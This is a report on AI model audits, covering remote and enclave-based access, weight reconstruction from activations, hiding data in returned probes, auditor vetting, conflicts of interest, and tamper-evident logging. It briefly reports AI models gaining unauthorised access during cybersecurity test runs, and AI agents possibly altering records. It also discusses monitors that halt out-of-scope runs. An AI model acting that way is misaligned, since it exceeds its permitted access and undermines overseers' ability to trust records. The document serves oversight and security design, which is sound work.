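NNsight can also compute gradients, alter weights and run training loops, so it covers most of what auditors want from de facto white-box access. NDIF can split a very large model, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, across many chips. Several researchers can share one loaded copy, so they don't each have to pay to run their own.

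But the designers built the system to make research easier rather than to protect secrets. The researcher chooses which values come back, and with an open model there is no reason to stop anyone saving the weights. A developer that wanted to keep its model secret would have to add checks on incoming code and outgoing results. Tlaie and Farrell cite NNsight, NDIF and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without taking possession of it, as evidence that technical solutions for secure audits are available. NNsight and NDIF are good evidence that remote experiments work, but weaker evidence that a developer can run them without leaks.

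### A lie detector as an example

Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a model's activations differ when it lies. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which turns the activations from one layer into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is another learned number. The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its matching weight. The value p is the estimated probability that the model is lying. Training adjusts w and b until the probe assigns high probabilities to known lies and low probabilities to honest replies.

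On a remote interface, the work could go as follows:

1. The auditor develops the code on a mock model, which behaves like a stand-in for the real one but contains nothing valuable. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind, in which auditors have complete access to mock versions of the model and its data.
2. The auditor sends the finished code, 3,000 conversations with labels for honest replies and lies, and the number of the layer to examine.
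3. The developer's system checks the code and runs it. The model reads each conversation, and the code records h at the end of the reply. It trains the probe on 2,000 conversations and tests it on the other 1,000.
4. The system returns the probe's AUROC, the score for how well it ranks lies above honest replies. If the rules permit, it also returns w and b.

What comes back can be tiny or very large. If h contains 8,192 numbers, the choices look like this:

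| Returned to the auditor | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The AUROC only | A few bytes |
| The trained probe (w and b), at four bytes per number | 33 kilobytes |
| One list of activations per conversation, at two bytes per number | 49 megabytes |
| Activations for every word fragment, with 1,000 fragments per conversation | 49 gigabytes |

If outgoing data is limited to one gigabyte a day, the last option would take 49 days. All the others fit into the first day. The probe is trained on the server, so the bulky data does not have to leave it.

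If the probe works well overall but unexpectedly fails on lies about the model's own abilities, the auditor will want to look at those cases, compare other layers and perhaps alter some activations. Each step can also run on the server, but if a person has to approve every request, an investigation that would take an afternoon in a secure room could take weeks. Automatic approval for common, low-risk results would avoid most of that delay.

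### Checking what leaves

A rule that forbids only the export of weights would not protect them. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying activations by tables of weights. If x is the list of numbers going into such a step and W is the table, the output is:

y = Wx

An auditor who receives both x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. With the inputs side by side in a square table X and the outputs in a table Y, the solution is:

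W = YX⁻¹

For a step with 8,192 input numbers, 8,192 sufficiently different inputs are enough to reconstruct its weights, apart from rounding errors. Each word fragment in a text provides one input, so about 6,000 words of English could be enough. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction, but note that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk.

It is useful to check what the auditor could work out from all the results together, since requests made on different days may each look harmless but reveal more when combined. To reduce this risk, the developer can return summaries, limit how many activations leave from neighbouring points in the model, or keep the full lists of activations on the server for further analysis.

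Small results can also leak secrets. Malicious code could hide other data in the 33 kilobytes that should contain the probe. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model this way would take about 30 million probes, which any sensible limit on the number of probes would prevent. But a ten-page training recipe of 30 kilobytes would fit in a single probe, so the developer should keep training documents off the machines that run the auditor's code.

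A remote auditor also has to trust that the server ran the right code on the right model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest comparing digital signatures or cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. This works only if the auditor can confirm that the fingerprint comes from the model loaded in memory. Providing that confirmation is one purpose of hardware enclaves.

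### Hardware enclaves

An enclave, or *trusted execution environment*, is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot look into. The hardware encrypts the data and detects tampering. It also produces a signed statement of which software it loaded. This process, called *attestation*, lets someone elsewhere check the software before sending any secrets.

An enclave protects different parties depending on who runs the machine. If the developer runs it, the enclave can hide the auditor's test questions from the developer and help prove what ran. If the auditor or a neutral host runs it, the enclave can hide the weights from them, which would make the Delaware arrangement more plausible for AI. The enclave doesn't stop approved code from returning too much information in either case, so the developer still needs to check the results.

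In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to protect models and data during remote audits, but wrote that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Later measurements have largely removed that doubt. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that running language models in enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips reduced throughput, the amount of text processed per second, by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses as inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss on a single H100, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

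The largest test comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at Confidential.ai. They ran models of up to 397 billion parameters on one computer with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with and without the protection, keeping everything else the same.

| Task on B200 chips | Speed lost with protection on |
|---|---|
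| One chip, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| One chip, with standard software | About 35% to 39% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four chips, long answers | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips, long answers | About 3% |
| 397-billion-parameter model on eight chips | 11% with shorter inputs, 2% with very long ones |
| Training on eight chips | About 10% to 12%, or 20% with a less precise number format |

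Developers rarely disclose the size of their closed frontier models, but a rough calculation shows what would fit on eight B200s. Each has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, for a total of 1,464. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each would take up 1,000 gigabytes and leave 464 for processing. Size alone is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss enclaves. Running a model across several computers is harder, because the protection blocks the usual fast route for moving data between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that arrangement.

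An audit may also run more slowly than these figures suggest. The small slowdowns depend on bundling the model's operations in advance and starting them together. In a small artificial test, protection made each step 2.41 times slower without bundling and only 1.04 times slower with it. Tools that read or change activations often interrupt the model between layers, which makes bundling difficult. Asad and Grunseid tested ordinary use and training, so the slowdown for interpretability work is still unknown.

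Collecting activations from existing conversations also involves reading a lot of text and generating little, and the enclave slows this kind of work most. On the 229-billion-parameter model with eight chips, it reduced speed by about 14% for short answers and 1% for long ones. Even a 14% loss would extend a 100-hour task only to about 116 hours, which is acceptable for an audit that lasts a few weeks.

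Asad and Grunseid assumed that the enclave's security guarantee holds. A skilled attacker may try to infer secrets from timing or power use without breaking the encryption. Tlaie and Farrell judged that these side-channel attacks require the abilities of the most capable states. To reduce such leaks, the hardware disables some detailed measurement tools, which makes it harder to find out why an experiment is slow.

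Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, so it would not need a protected area of the chip. Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models.

### Choosing between a room and an interface

Neither arrangement is better on every count.

| | Secure room | Remote interface |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Strong physical control, but auditors may remember secrets or notice unrelated work | Auditors see less of the company, but stolen logins and missed leaks can be exploited from afar |
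| Depth | Can combine the model with documents and staff interviews | Well suited to experiments, less so to confidential documents |
| Cost | Travel, supervision and a room for every audit | Expensive to build, cheaper to reuse |
| Following a surprise | Quick if the tools and computing power are there | Quick within the permitted functions, slow beyond them |

Casper and colleagues expect a secure room to give auditors more flexible and efficient access than an interface, with less risk that someone leaks or reconstructs the model. This is plausible for exploratory work, but less so for a fixed test that the auditor repeats on every new version, since the auditor would have to travel each time to run the same code.

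Many audits could combine remote access with visits to a secure room. Auditors could run experiments remotely for several weeks, then visit to read the training records that explain what they found. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive to share directly, they suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it. This would protect the original text, but the auditors would have to rely on the system's output to include the important parts. If the developer supplies that system, the auditors should at least be able to test it on documents whose contents they know.

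Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site audits because the developer can fully control access to weights and training data, and because it is easier to meet a particular country's legal requirements. Yet they called this format "currently unfeasible" because no international body has the authority to inspect AI developers, and governments may resist foreign inspectors as an espionage risk or a threat to their sovereignty.

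According to Casper and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 nuclear inspectors from about 80 countries. It works under treaties that have no equivalent in AI. Tlaie and Farrell urged governments to agree on a similar body for AI. In the meantime, they recommended voluntary visits with deeper access than auditors had at the time.

The 2026 audits inside Anthropic and OpenAI showed that on-site audits are feasible when the developer agrees to them. Calling on-site audits "unfeasible" was therefore too broad, but the obstacle that Tlaie and Farrell described still applies when a government wants to send inspectors to an unwilling company in another country.

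### RUSI's case for shared rules

At present, each developer and auditor can negotiate a different arrangement. Hurel and colleagues propose shared standards for granting, securing, monitoring and ending access, but not a common building or computer system for all audits. Their framework came from a taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

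The framework matches safeguards to particular losses. To prevent theft of the model, it recommends enclaves and "no-export environments", where auditors can work but cannot remove data. To protect training methods, it recommends separating systems from one another and offering interfaces that serve only the agreed evaluation. Secure handling areas and software that detects outgoing sensitive data would reduce accidental exposure.

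Some of these measures would need exceptions. A strict no-export environment would keep even the audit's conclusions inside, so someone has to approve what leaves. An interface limited to one agreed evaluation would suit a fairness test, but it would stop an auditor who finds an unexpected sign of deception from examining another layer. Hurel and colleagues want developers to make excess data hard to extract without denying auditors adequate access. The access terms could help by reserving time and computing power for unplanned tests and providing a fast way to approve them.

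The framework makes developers responsible for all the technical controls and treats most procedures and contract terms as a joint task. This is practical because developers know their own systems best, but it also means that the company under audit builds the filters that determine what the auditors see. Auditors could check those filters by submitting test requests with known answers before the audit begins.

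With shared standards, auditors would not have to learn a new system for every developer, and results would be easier to compare. Hurel and colleagues also want the parties to adopt common names for access levels, report security incidents and revise the risk ratings as evidence accumulates. Their framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but leaves out government regulators, so it does not address compulsory inspections.

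A shared technical facility could spread the cost of a secure interface over several developers, but a single break-in might expose all of them. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* call for information sought ideas from suppliers of relevant technologies, including confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, and cross-domain systems, which control the movement of data between networks with different levels of security. Cross-domain systems could help check outgoing results, although people would still have to decide which results auditors may take away.

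## Choosing, vetting and restricting the auditors

Secure rooms and filtered interfaces limit what auditors can carry out on a device, but not what they remember. They also don't address the conflict of interest when auditors would like a job at the company they are examining. Protection against these risks depends on who is chosen and what conditions they accept, some to protect the developer's secrets and others to keep the findings honest.

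| Check | Loss it addresses | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and background check | An impostor or known fraudster gets a login | A reliable person who changes later |
| Government security clearance | A foreign intelligence service plants or recruits an auditor | Carelessness, or bias in the company's favour |
| Disclosure of interests | Readers trust a finding without knowing about the auditor's ties | The bias itself |
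| Limits on shares and outside work | An auditor profits from a finding, or passes secrets to another employer | Hopes of a future job |
| Training in handling secrets | Accidental leaks | Deliberate ones |
| Approval of named individuals | A login or document circulates within the auditor's organisation | Misuse by the approved person |
| Cooling-off period | An auditor takes secrets to a rival, or does favours for a future employer | Private conversations, and moves after the period ends |

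### Identity, clearance and named access

A background check confirms an auditor's identity, past jobs and criminal record. For a government clearance such as the UK's Developed Vetting, which allows regular access to top-secret material, investigators also interview the applicant and examine their finances, relationships and foreign contacts. This can reveal weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit and that a company's own checks would probably miss. Both methods judge people mainly on their past, so someone who passes may still leak secrets later. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied files from the US National Security Agency.

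A developer can approve a whole auditing organisation or only named people within it. If it approves named people, it can trace each login to one person, and the rest of the organisation sees nothing secret. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs a country's consent for each inspector it assigns there, partly to protect industrial secrets, as Charnock and colleagues note. The disadvantage is that named people are harder to replace. If a specialist falls ill during a six-week audit and checks on a replacement take two weeks, the team loses that expertise for a third of the audit. Auditors can avoid this by having reserves checked in advance.

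Training auditors is cheap and addresses carelessness, which vetting does not. Auditors need to know which facts are secret and what to do when a stranger at a conference asks unusually well-informed questions.

### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie that could tempt an auditor to be too lenient or too harsh with a company. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that requires auditors to disclose such ties. It also bans payment that depends on the results and forbids the developer from controlling the auditor.

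*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has gaps. AEF-1's question about employment asks only whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the provider last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

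One of the evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered no to the employment question. The answer was accurate, because talks are not employment, but the question did not cover the talks. METR did not hide them, since Bak-Coleman's evidence is METR's own disclosures. Under a stricter rule, US federal officials generally commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job.

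AEF-1 is also less strict about auditors' ties to competitors than about their ties to the company under audit. It requires auditors to disclose a competitor's shareholding in them but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of the auditors who would work inside OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an investor that competes with OpenAI could gain both from a harsh report on OpenAI and from learning its methods. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they let a panel member with links to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

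Bak-Coleman's cases show that readers could not rely on the checklist to reveal a tie, though none shows that a tie changed a finding. A question covering the past four years and any current job talks would close the largest gap with almost no extra effort.

Disclosure alone is not enough when auditors own shares in the company they audit, because they can lose money by reporting a fault. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company and that other team members disclose theirs. They chose this compromise because many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Former employees may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private, and an index fund can include shares in several AI developers.

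### Cooling-off periods

An audit contract needs to bar auditors from joining the developer's competitors, to protect the developer's secrets, and from joining the developer itself, to protect the findings. A developer that cares only about its secrets may leave out the second clause. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who have just left a developer, so that they do not audit their former colleagues.

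How long a bar on joining competitors should last depends on how quickly the secrets lose value. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a one-year bar gives:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

The field would become almost three times as efficient in that year, and competitors would probably have discovered or surpassed many of the techniques an auditor had seen. A year is therefore a reasonable starting point, although it would not protect the few ideas that stay valuable for much longer.

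A cooling-off clause may not hold up in a Californian court unless a statute backs it, because California law voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. Charnock and colleagues say that cooling-off periods also restrict careers and make it harder to recruit auditors. An outside funder could pay auditors during the waiting period, but that would raise the cost of every audit.

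Where a long ban on recent employees would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task under a lead auditor without such ties. The lead could become a figurehead while the subcontractor does the real work. Requiring the lead to sign the findings may help, since signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

### The Huawei centre

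The UK has tried an arrangement in which a company employed the auditors and the government vetted them. The Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined Huawei's products, including their source code, for flaws that could endanger British networks. Huawei employed them, but they held Developed Vetting, a UK government security clearance.

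In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. It wanted staff from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, to run the centre. A government review decided to leave the staff with Huawei, where they had easier access to its code and engineers, but gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments. The review also led to an oversight board, set up in 2014 and chaired by the head of GCHQ's cyber security arm, with a Huawei executive as deputy and other members from government and British telecoms companies. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board concluded that it was.

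The board's first annual reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it gave only limited assurance that the centre could manage the risks. In 2019 it reported serious faults in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the previous year's problems. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, spanning four versions. Having so many copies makes it hard to be sure that a security fix reaches them all. The centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it examined matched the software running in British networks. The government's experts blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. The board again gave only limited assurance in 2020.

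Huawei's money evidently did not prevent harsh findings. The company did not control the senior appointments, and a board with a government chair published the results. Huawei also had a commercial reason to tolerate the findings, because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. Years of criticism still did not make it fix the underlying problems. In July 2020, after new US sanctions made the company's future products harder to vet, the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

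Unlike the British government, which wanted cleared staff because it distrusted the company, an AI developer wants vetting because it distrusts the auditors. But the trade-off is similar to one that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes. Auditors on an AI developer's own staff expose fewer secrets to outsiders, but raise more doubts about independence than a wholly external team.

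### Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

US regulators have long placed inspectors inside the organisations they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps inspectors continuously at national banks with assets above $500 billion. Both agencies rotate their inspectors, because someone who spends years in the same building may come to see problems as the staff do.

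| | Nuclear plants (NRC) | Largest national banks (OCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest normal posting | Seven years at one site | Five years for the examiner in charge |
| Jobs afterwards | No general bar on working for the plant, but a permanent ban on representing it to the government on specific matters the inspector handled | One-year bar on paid work for the bank, including consulting |
| Who the job rule covers | Federal officials generally | Senior examiners who spent at least two of their last 12 months at the agency in charge of examining that bank |

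An examiner who breaks the bank rule can face a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban from the industry of up to five years. Congress passed the rule in 2004 after the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank took a job there and investigators found serious failures in the bank's controls against money laundering. The rule does not cover junior examiners, and it leaves senior ones free to join a competing bank immediately. It discourages examiners from doing favours for a future employer, but doesn't stop them from taking a bank's secrets to a competitor. An AI developer would put protecting its secrets first, which is a reason not to let it draft the cooling-off terms alone.

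Rotating auditors every five years does little to stop them from deferring to the developer, because deference can begin much sooner. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study how it supervised banks, and one person told him that new examiners began to defer to the bank within three weeks. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an auditor's coworkers who are not based inside the developer review the findings from time to time. This also avoids the loss of continuity when a replacement has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

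AI developers have far more say over who inspects them than regulated companies do. A nuclear plant, for example, cannot turn away a resident inspector for being too critical. It must give resident inspectors the same access as its regular employees once they have identified themselves and met the plant's security and safety rules.

### Who approves the auditors

An AI developer has good reason to refuse an auditor with close ties to a competitor. But the power to refuse auditors also lets it reject someone who has criticised its safety record, and outsiders may be unable to tell which reason applied. Even if the developer refuses no one, an auditing organisation that wants to start on time may not nominate the developer's sharpest critic.

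Nuclear inspection shows how a right to approve inspectors can weaken oversight. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for about a third of the IAEA's core group of most experienced inspectors in the country. The agency condemned the decision but could not send them back. Under the agency's standard agreement with member states, its governing board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections. The board cannot force a country to admit anyone, but taking up the refusals makes them public and puts diplomatic pressure on the country.

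OpenAI approves each person the research lab Transluce sends to work inside the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Stated grounds are better than an unexplained veto, but "confidentiality" could cover a great deal if the company alone interprets it. Under a stricter rule, the developer could refuse an auditor only for a specific security reason, given in writing to someone outside the company. The auditors could then publish the number of refusals. Developers could adopt this rule immediately, because it requires no new institution, only a person both sides trust to settle disputes.

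Accreditation, or formal approval by an outside body, would give that body more of the decision about who can audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional certificates for specialties such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work. The proposed accrediting body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US non-profit that Congress created to supervise financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments would appoint members of its board, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for one country or industry to control the body.

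A purely governmental accreditor would have more power to enforce its decisions, but might favour its own citizens or exclude auditors for political reasons. A private one could move faster, provided the auditors do not run it. For now, the main standard comes from an association of evaluators that Transluce, according to its *Governance* page, founded and chairs. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the association's twelve members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry.

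Even a well-run accreditor can only certify that auditors are competent and follow the rules. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was licensed and highly regarded. If developers can choose their auditor from the accredited list, they can still pick the most lenient one.

### Who pays them

An auditor whose next contract depends on the client has a reason to soften a finding even if nobody asks for it. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider it insufficient to ban payments that depend on the result. They also want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. If every client paid the same amount, the smallest possible number of clients would be:

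1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 clients, or 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7 clients

Few companies build frontier models, so a firm that audits only them would struggle to meet either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that firms could take on other work. This work should not include consulting for the developers they audit. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a harsh audit could have lost the firm both fees.

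Government agencies can depend financially on the companies they oversee, too. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator, relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and those banks could switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. The agency identified serious problems at the bank for years without forcing it to correct them, and in 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in US history.

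In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations say that developers should not own or govern the organisations whose staff they host, have other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. The signatories also want auditors to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

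Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. It names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the forum's condition on other business.

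Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without a direct contract between auditor and developer. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Business customers in high-stakes sectors could contribute, or a regulator could run a fund financed by an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

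The best evidence on making auditors independent comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in this group also reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things together, so its results don't isolate the effect of the payment method. A chimney measurement is also much easier to repeat than an open-ended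 investigation of an AI model.

Outside funding leaves two problems. Donors may have stakes in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 does not require auditors to disclose such stakes. Auditors the developer does not pay also still need its permission to return, and an organisation that specialises in frontier models has little to do without access to them. The Gujarat design dealt with the second problem because the factories did not choose their auditors. An AI version would need an outside body to assign and pay the auditors, and probably a law requiring developers to accept them. Until then, a contract that guarantees several audits would at least delay the point at which a developer can end access in retaliation for a critical report.

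### A small pool of qualified people

These rules apply to very few people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed a few hundred people to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

Restrictions that look modest separately can exhaust such a pool when combined. Suppose that 300 people are available, half have the right nationality, two-thirds of those have no recent ties to the developer, and one in five of the remainder can analyse a model's internals:

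300 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 20 people

If five developers want audits at the same time and nobody may work for two competitors in the same year, an even split of 20 auditors gives each developer four. These numbers are invented, but the way restrictions combine to shrink the pool explains why Charnock and colleagues reject a blanket ban on anyone with past links to a developer. They prefer to disclose and manage most conflicts of interest.

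Clearance rules shrink the pool of auditors for reasons that have little to do with skill. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. The UK normally expects applicants for Developed Vetting to have lived in the country for ten years, and the process can take months. Many AI researchers work outside the country of their birth and would not meet such requirements. Brundage and colleagues also point to laws that hinder cross-border audits, including Chinese rules on storing data locally and US export controls.

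A shortage of qualified auditors can even weaken a legal duty to hire them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign up must use independent external evaluators, but only if they can find qualified ones. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what to require of these evaluators. If the requirements are too strict, more developers can claim that they found nobody suitable.

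Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting auditors from universities, where graduate students and professors have many of the necessary technical skills and could use the extra income. This would enlarge the pool quickly, though many of those students will later apply for jobs at the companies they audit. Matching background checks to the sensitivity of the material would also enlarge the pool. An auditor who tests whether a model flatters its users, on a locked-down machine with no access to the training recipe, hardly needs a top-secret clearance. Developers and governments could require clearance only for work on classified threats or the defences around the weights, and admit foreign specialists to other work after an ordinary background check.

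## Logging what auditors do

A log records what auditors do on a computer system during an audit. The developer can use it to catch a leak in progress or to work out later how one happened. But a detailed log also records the auditors' tests, and the developer being audited usually holds it.

### What a log can record

| Record | Misuse it can expose | What the developer can learn about the audit |
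|---|---|---|
| Logins and room entry | A stolen password, or a visit outside agreed hours | Who is working on the audit, and when |
| Files opened | Someone reading documents unrelated to the audit | Which decisions or staff the auditors are looking into |
| Queries and replies | Copying the model by training an imitation on its answers | The test questions |
| Code run | An attempt to reconstruct the weights | The auditors' methods |
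| Results exported | Secrets leaving the system | Findings, before the auditors report them |
| Screen recordings | Someone copying text by hand | Nearly everything, including draft notes |

Reviewers check the logs against role-based permissions, which list what each auditor role allows. An auditor who tests for fairness might have permission to query the model but not to read training documents. If someone tries to open one of those documents from that auditor's account, the system should refuse and log the attempt. The auditor may have made a mistake, or someone else may be using the account.

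Auditors can also misuse their access without exceeding their permissions, for example by reconstructing weights from activations they are allowed to request. A reviewer would look for thousands of requests for the same layer's inputs and outputs, perhaps spread over several accounts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest that software might recognise some of these attacks by their systematic pattern of queries, but describe this as hypothetical.

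### Alerts and later investigation

Auditing organisations also log their own staff's activity. METR (2026) sends logs from most of its platforms to a central monitoring system, where detection rules check for hijacked accounts, unauthorised data access and unusual computer activity. The system can prompt a staff member to confirm a new login, and it escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. Researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to work on. METR also keeps a separate record of slips and near misses, including careless remarks, which monitoring software would not detect.

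Alerts are harder to tune for auditors than for office staff, because a good audit involves a lot of unusual activity. A search for inputs that make a model fail looks much like an attack. If auditors take 20,000 logged actions a day and the rules wrongly flag 0.1% of them, reviewers get 20 false alerts daily and may start to dismiss them. Auditors can reduce false alerts by telling reviewers roughly what kind of experiment to expect, though this reveals part of the audit plan.

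Some problems come to light only when people go back through old records. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, which is how it found the three cases of unauthorised access by its models. Checking a small sample would probably have missed them. If each incident took up one run, the chance that a random 1% sample would include at least one is:

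1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had generally relied on automated reviews of samples after outside evaluations. The company now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor every run continuously. If the model goes beyond the agreed scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. These monitors watch the AI model, not the auditors, but reviewing only a sample of auditors' activity can also miss violations in the rest.

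A later investigation also depends on how long the developer keeps the logs. The theft of a training method might go unnoticed until a competitor releases a model many months after the audit. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have them by then.

### A log that nobody can quietly alter

Someone who leaks a secret may try to edit the log afterwards. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, written H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find a different text that matches it. The log computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

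h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The first entry has no predecessor, so both sides agree on a starting value, h(0). The table shows a log with three entries, in which someone later changes the second from "opens the training recipe" to "opens the test results". The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Fingerprint in the original log | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
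|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:02, auditor 7 logs in | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2. 10:15, auditor 7 opens the training recipe | 92c7 | d03e |
| 3. 11:40, auditor 7 logs out | e815 | 6b58 |

A checker who recomputes the second fingerprint gets d03e, but the log still contains 92c7. The person who made the change could replace 92c7 with d03e, but the third fingerprint depends on the second, so recomputing it would then give 6b58 instead of the logged e815. To hide the change, that person would have to replace every fingerprint from the second to the end of the log.

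Anyone who holds the only copy of the log can do that easily, because a computer can recalculate a long chain in seconds. Giving fingerprints to someone else protects against this. If the auditor received e815 at 11:40 and the rewritten log ends in 6b58, the auditor can tell that the log was changed. The developer could send the auditor the latest fingerprint every hour, which would take almost no effort and would make an edit to anything older than an hour detectable.

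A matching chain proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the auditor received the fingerprint, and the entries may have been inaccurate or incomplete from the start. If the software never recorded that someone opened the recipe, the chain has no gap and every fingerprint still matches. An entry also identifies only an account, which someone other than its owner may have been using. Comparing separately kept records helps detect both problems. For example, the auditors may have a list of 3,000 queries when the developer's log contains 2,950, or an account may be active in the secure room when the door records show that its owner had left.

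Auditors could use the same protection on the records they examine. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, used OpenAI's own model for their analysis and could not rule out that AI agents had altered some records.

A trustworthy log can also clear an auditor of a false accusation. If part of a training recipe appears online and the developer suspects the auditors, the log may show that none of them opened the document, or that they opened only a version older than the leaked passage. The log cannot clear an auditor who read the passage but did not leak it. And if the developer has the only copy of the log, an accused auditor has to get the evidence from the accuser. Auditors should therefore ask for the fingerprints and the right to inspect entries about themselves.

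### What the developer can learn from the log

A developer that reads the auditors' queries could train its next model on them, or prepare for the next audit by fixing only what the last one measured. If file records show that auditors keep returning to one team's training decisions, managers can also guess whom the auditors suspect and speak to that team first.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and cut pollution properly only during the test. Volkswagen could write this software because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need such a detector, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

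Knowing only the measure can be enough to game it. Suppose an auditor scores a safety filter on the share of harmful requests it blocks:

share blocked = harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests

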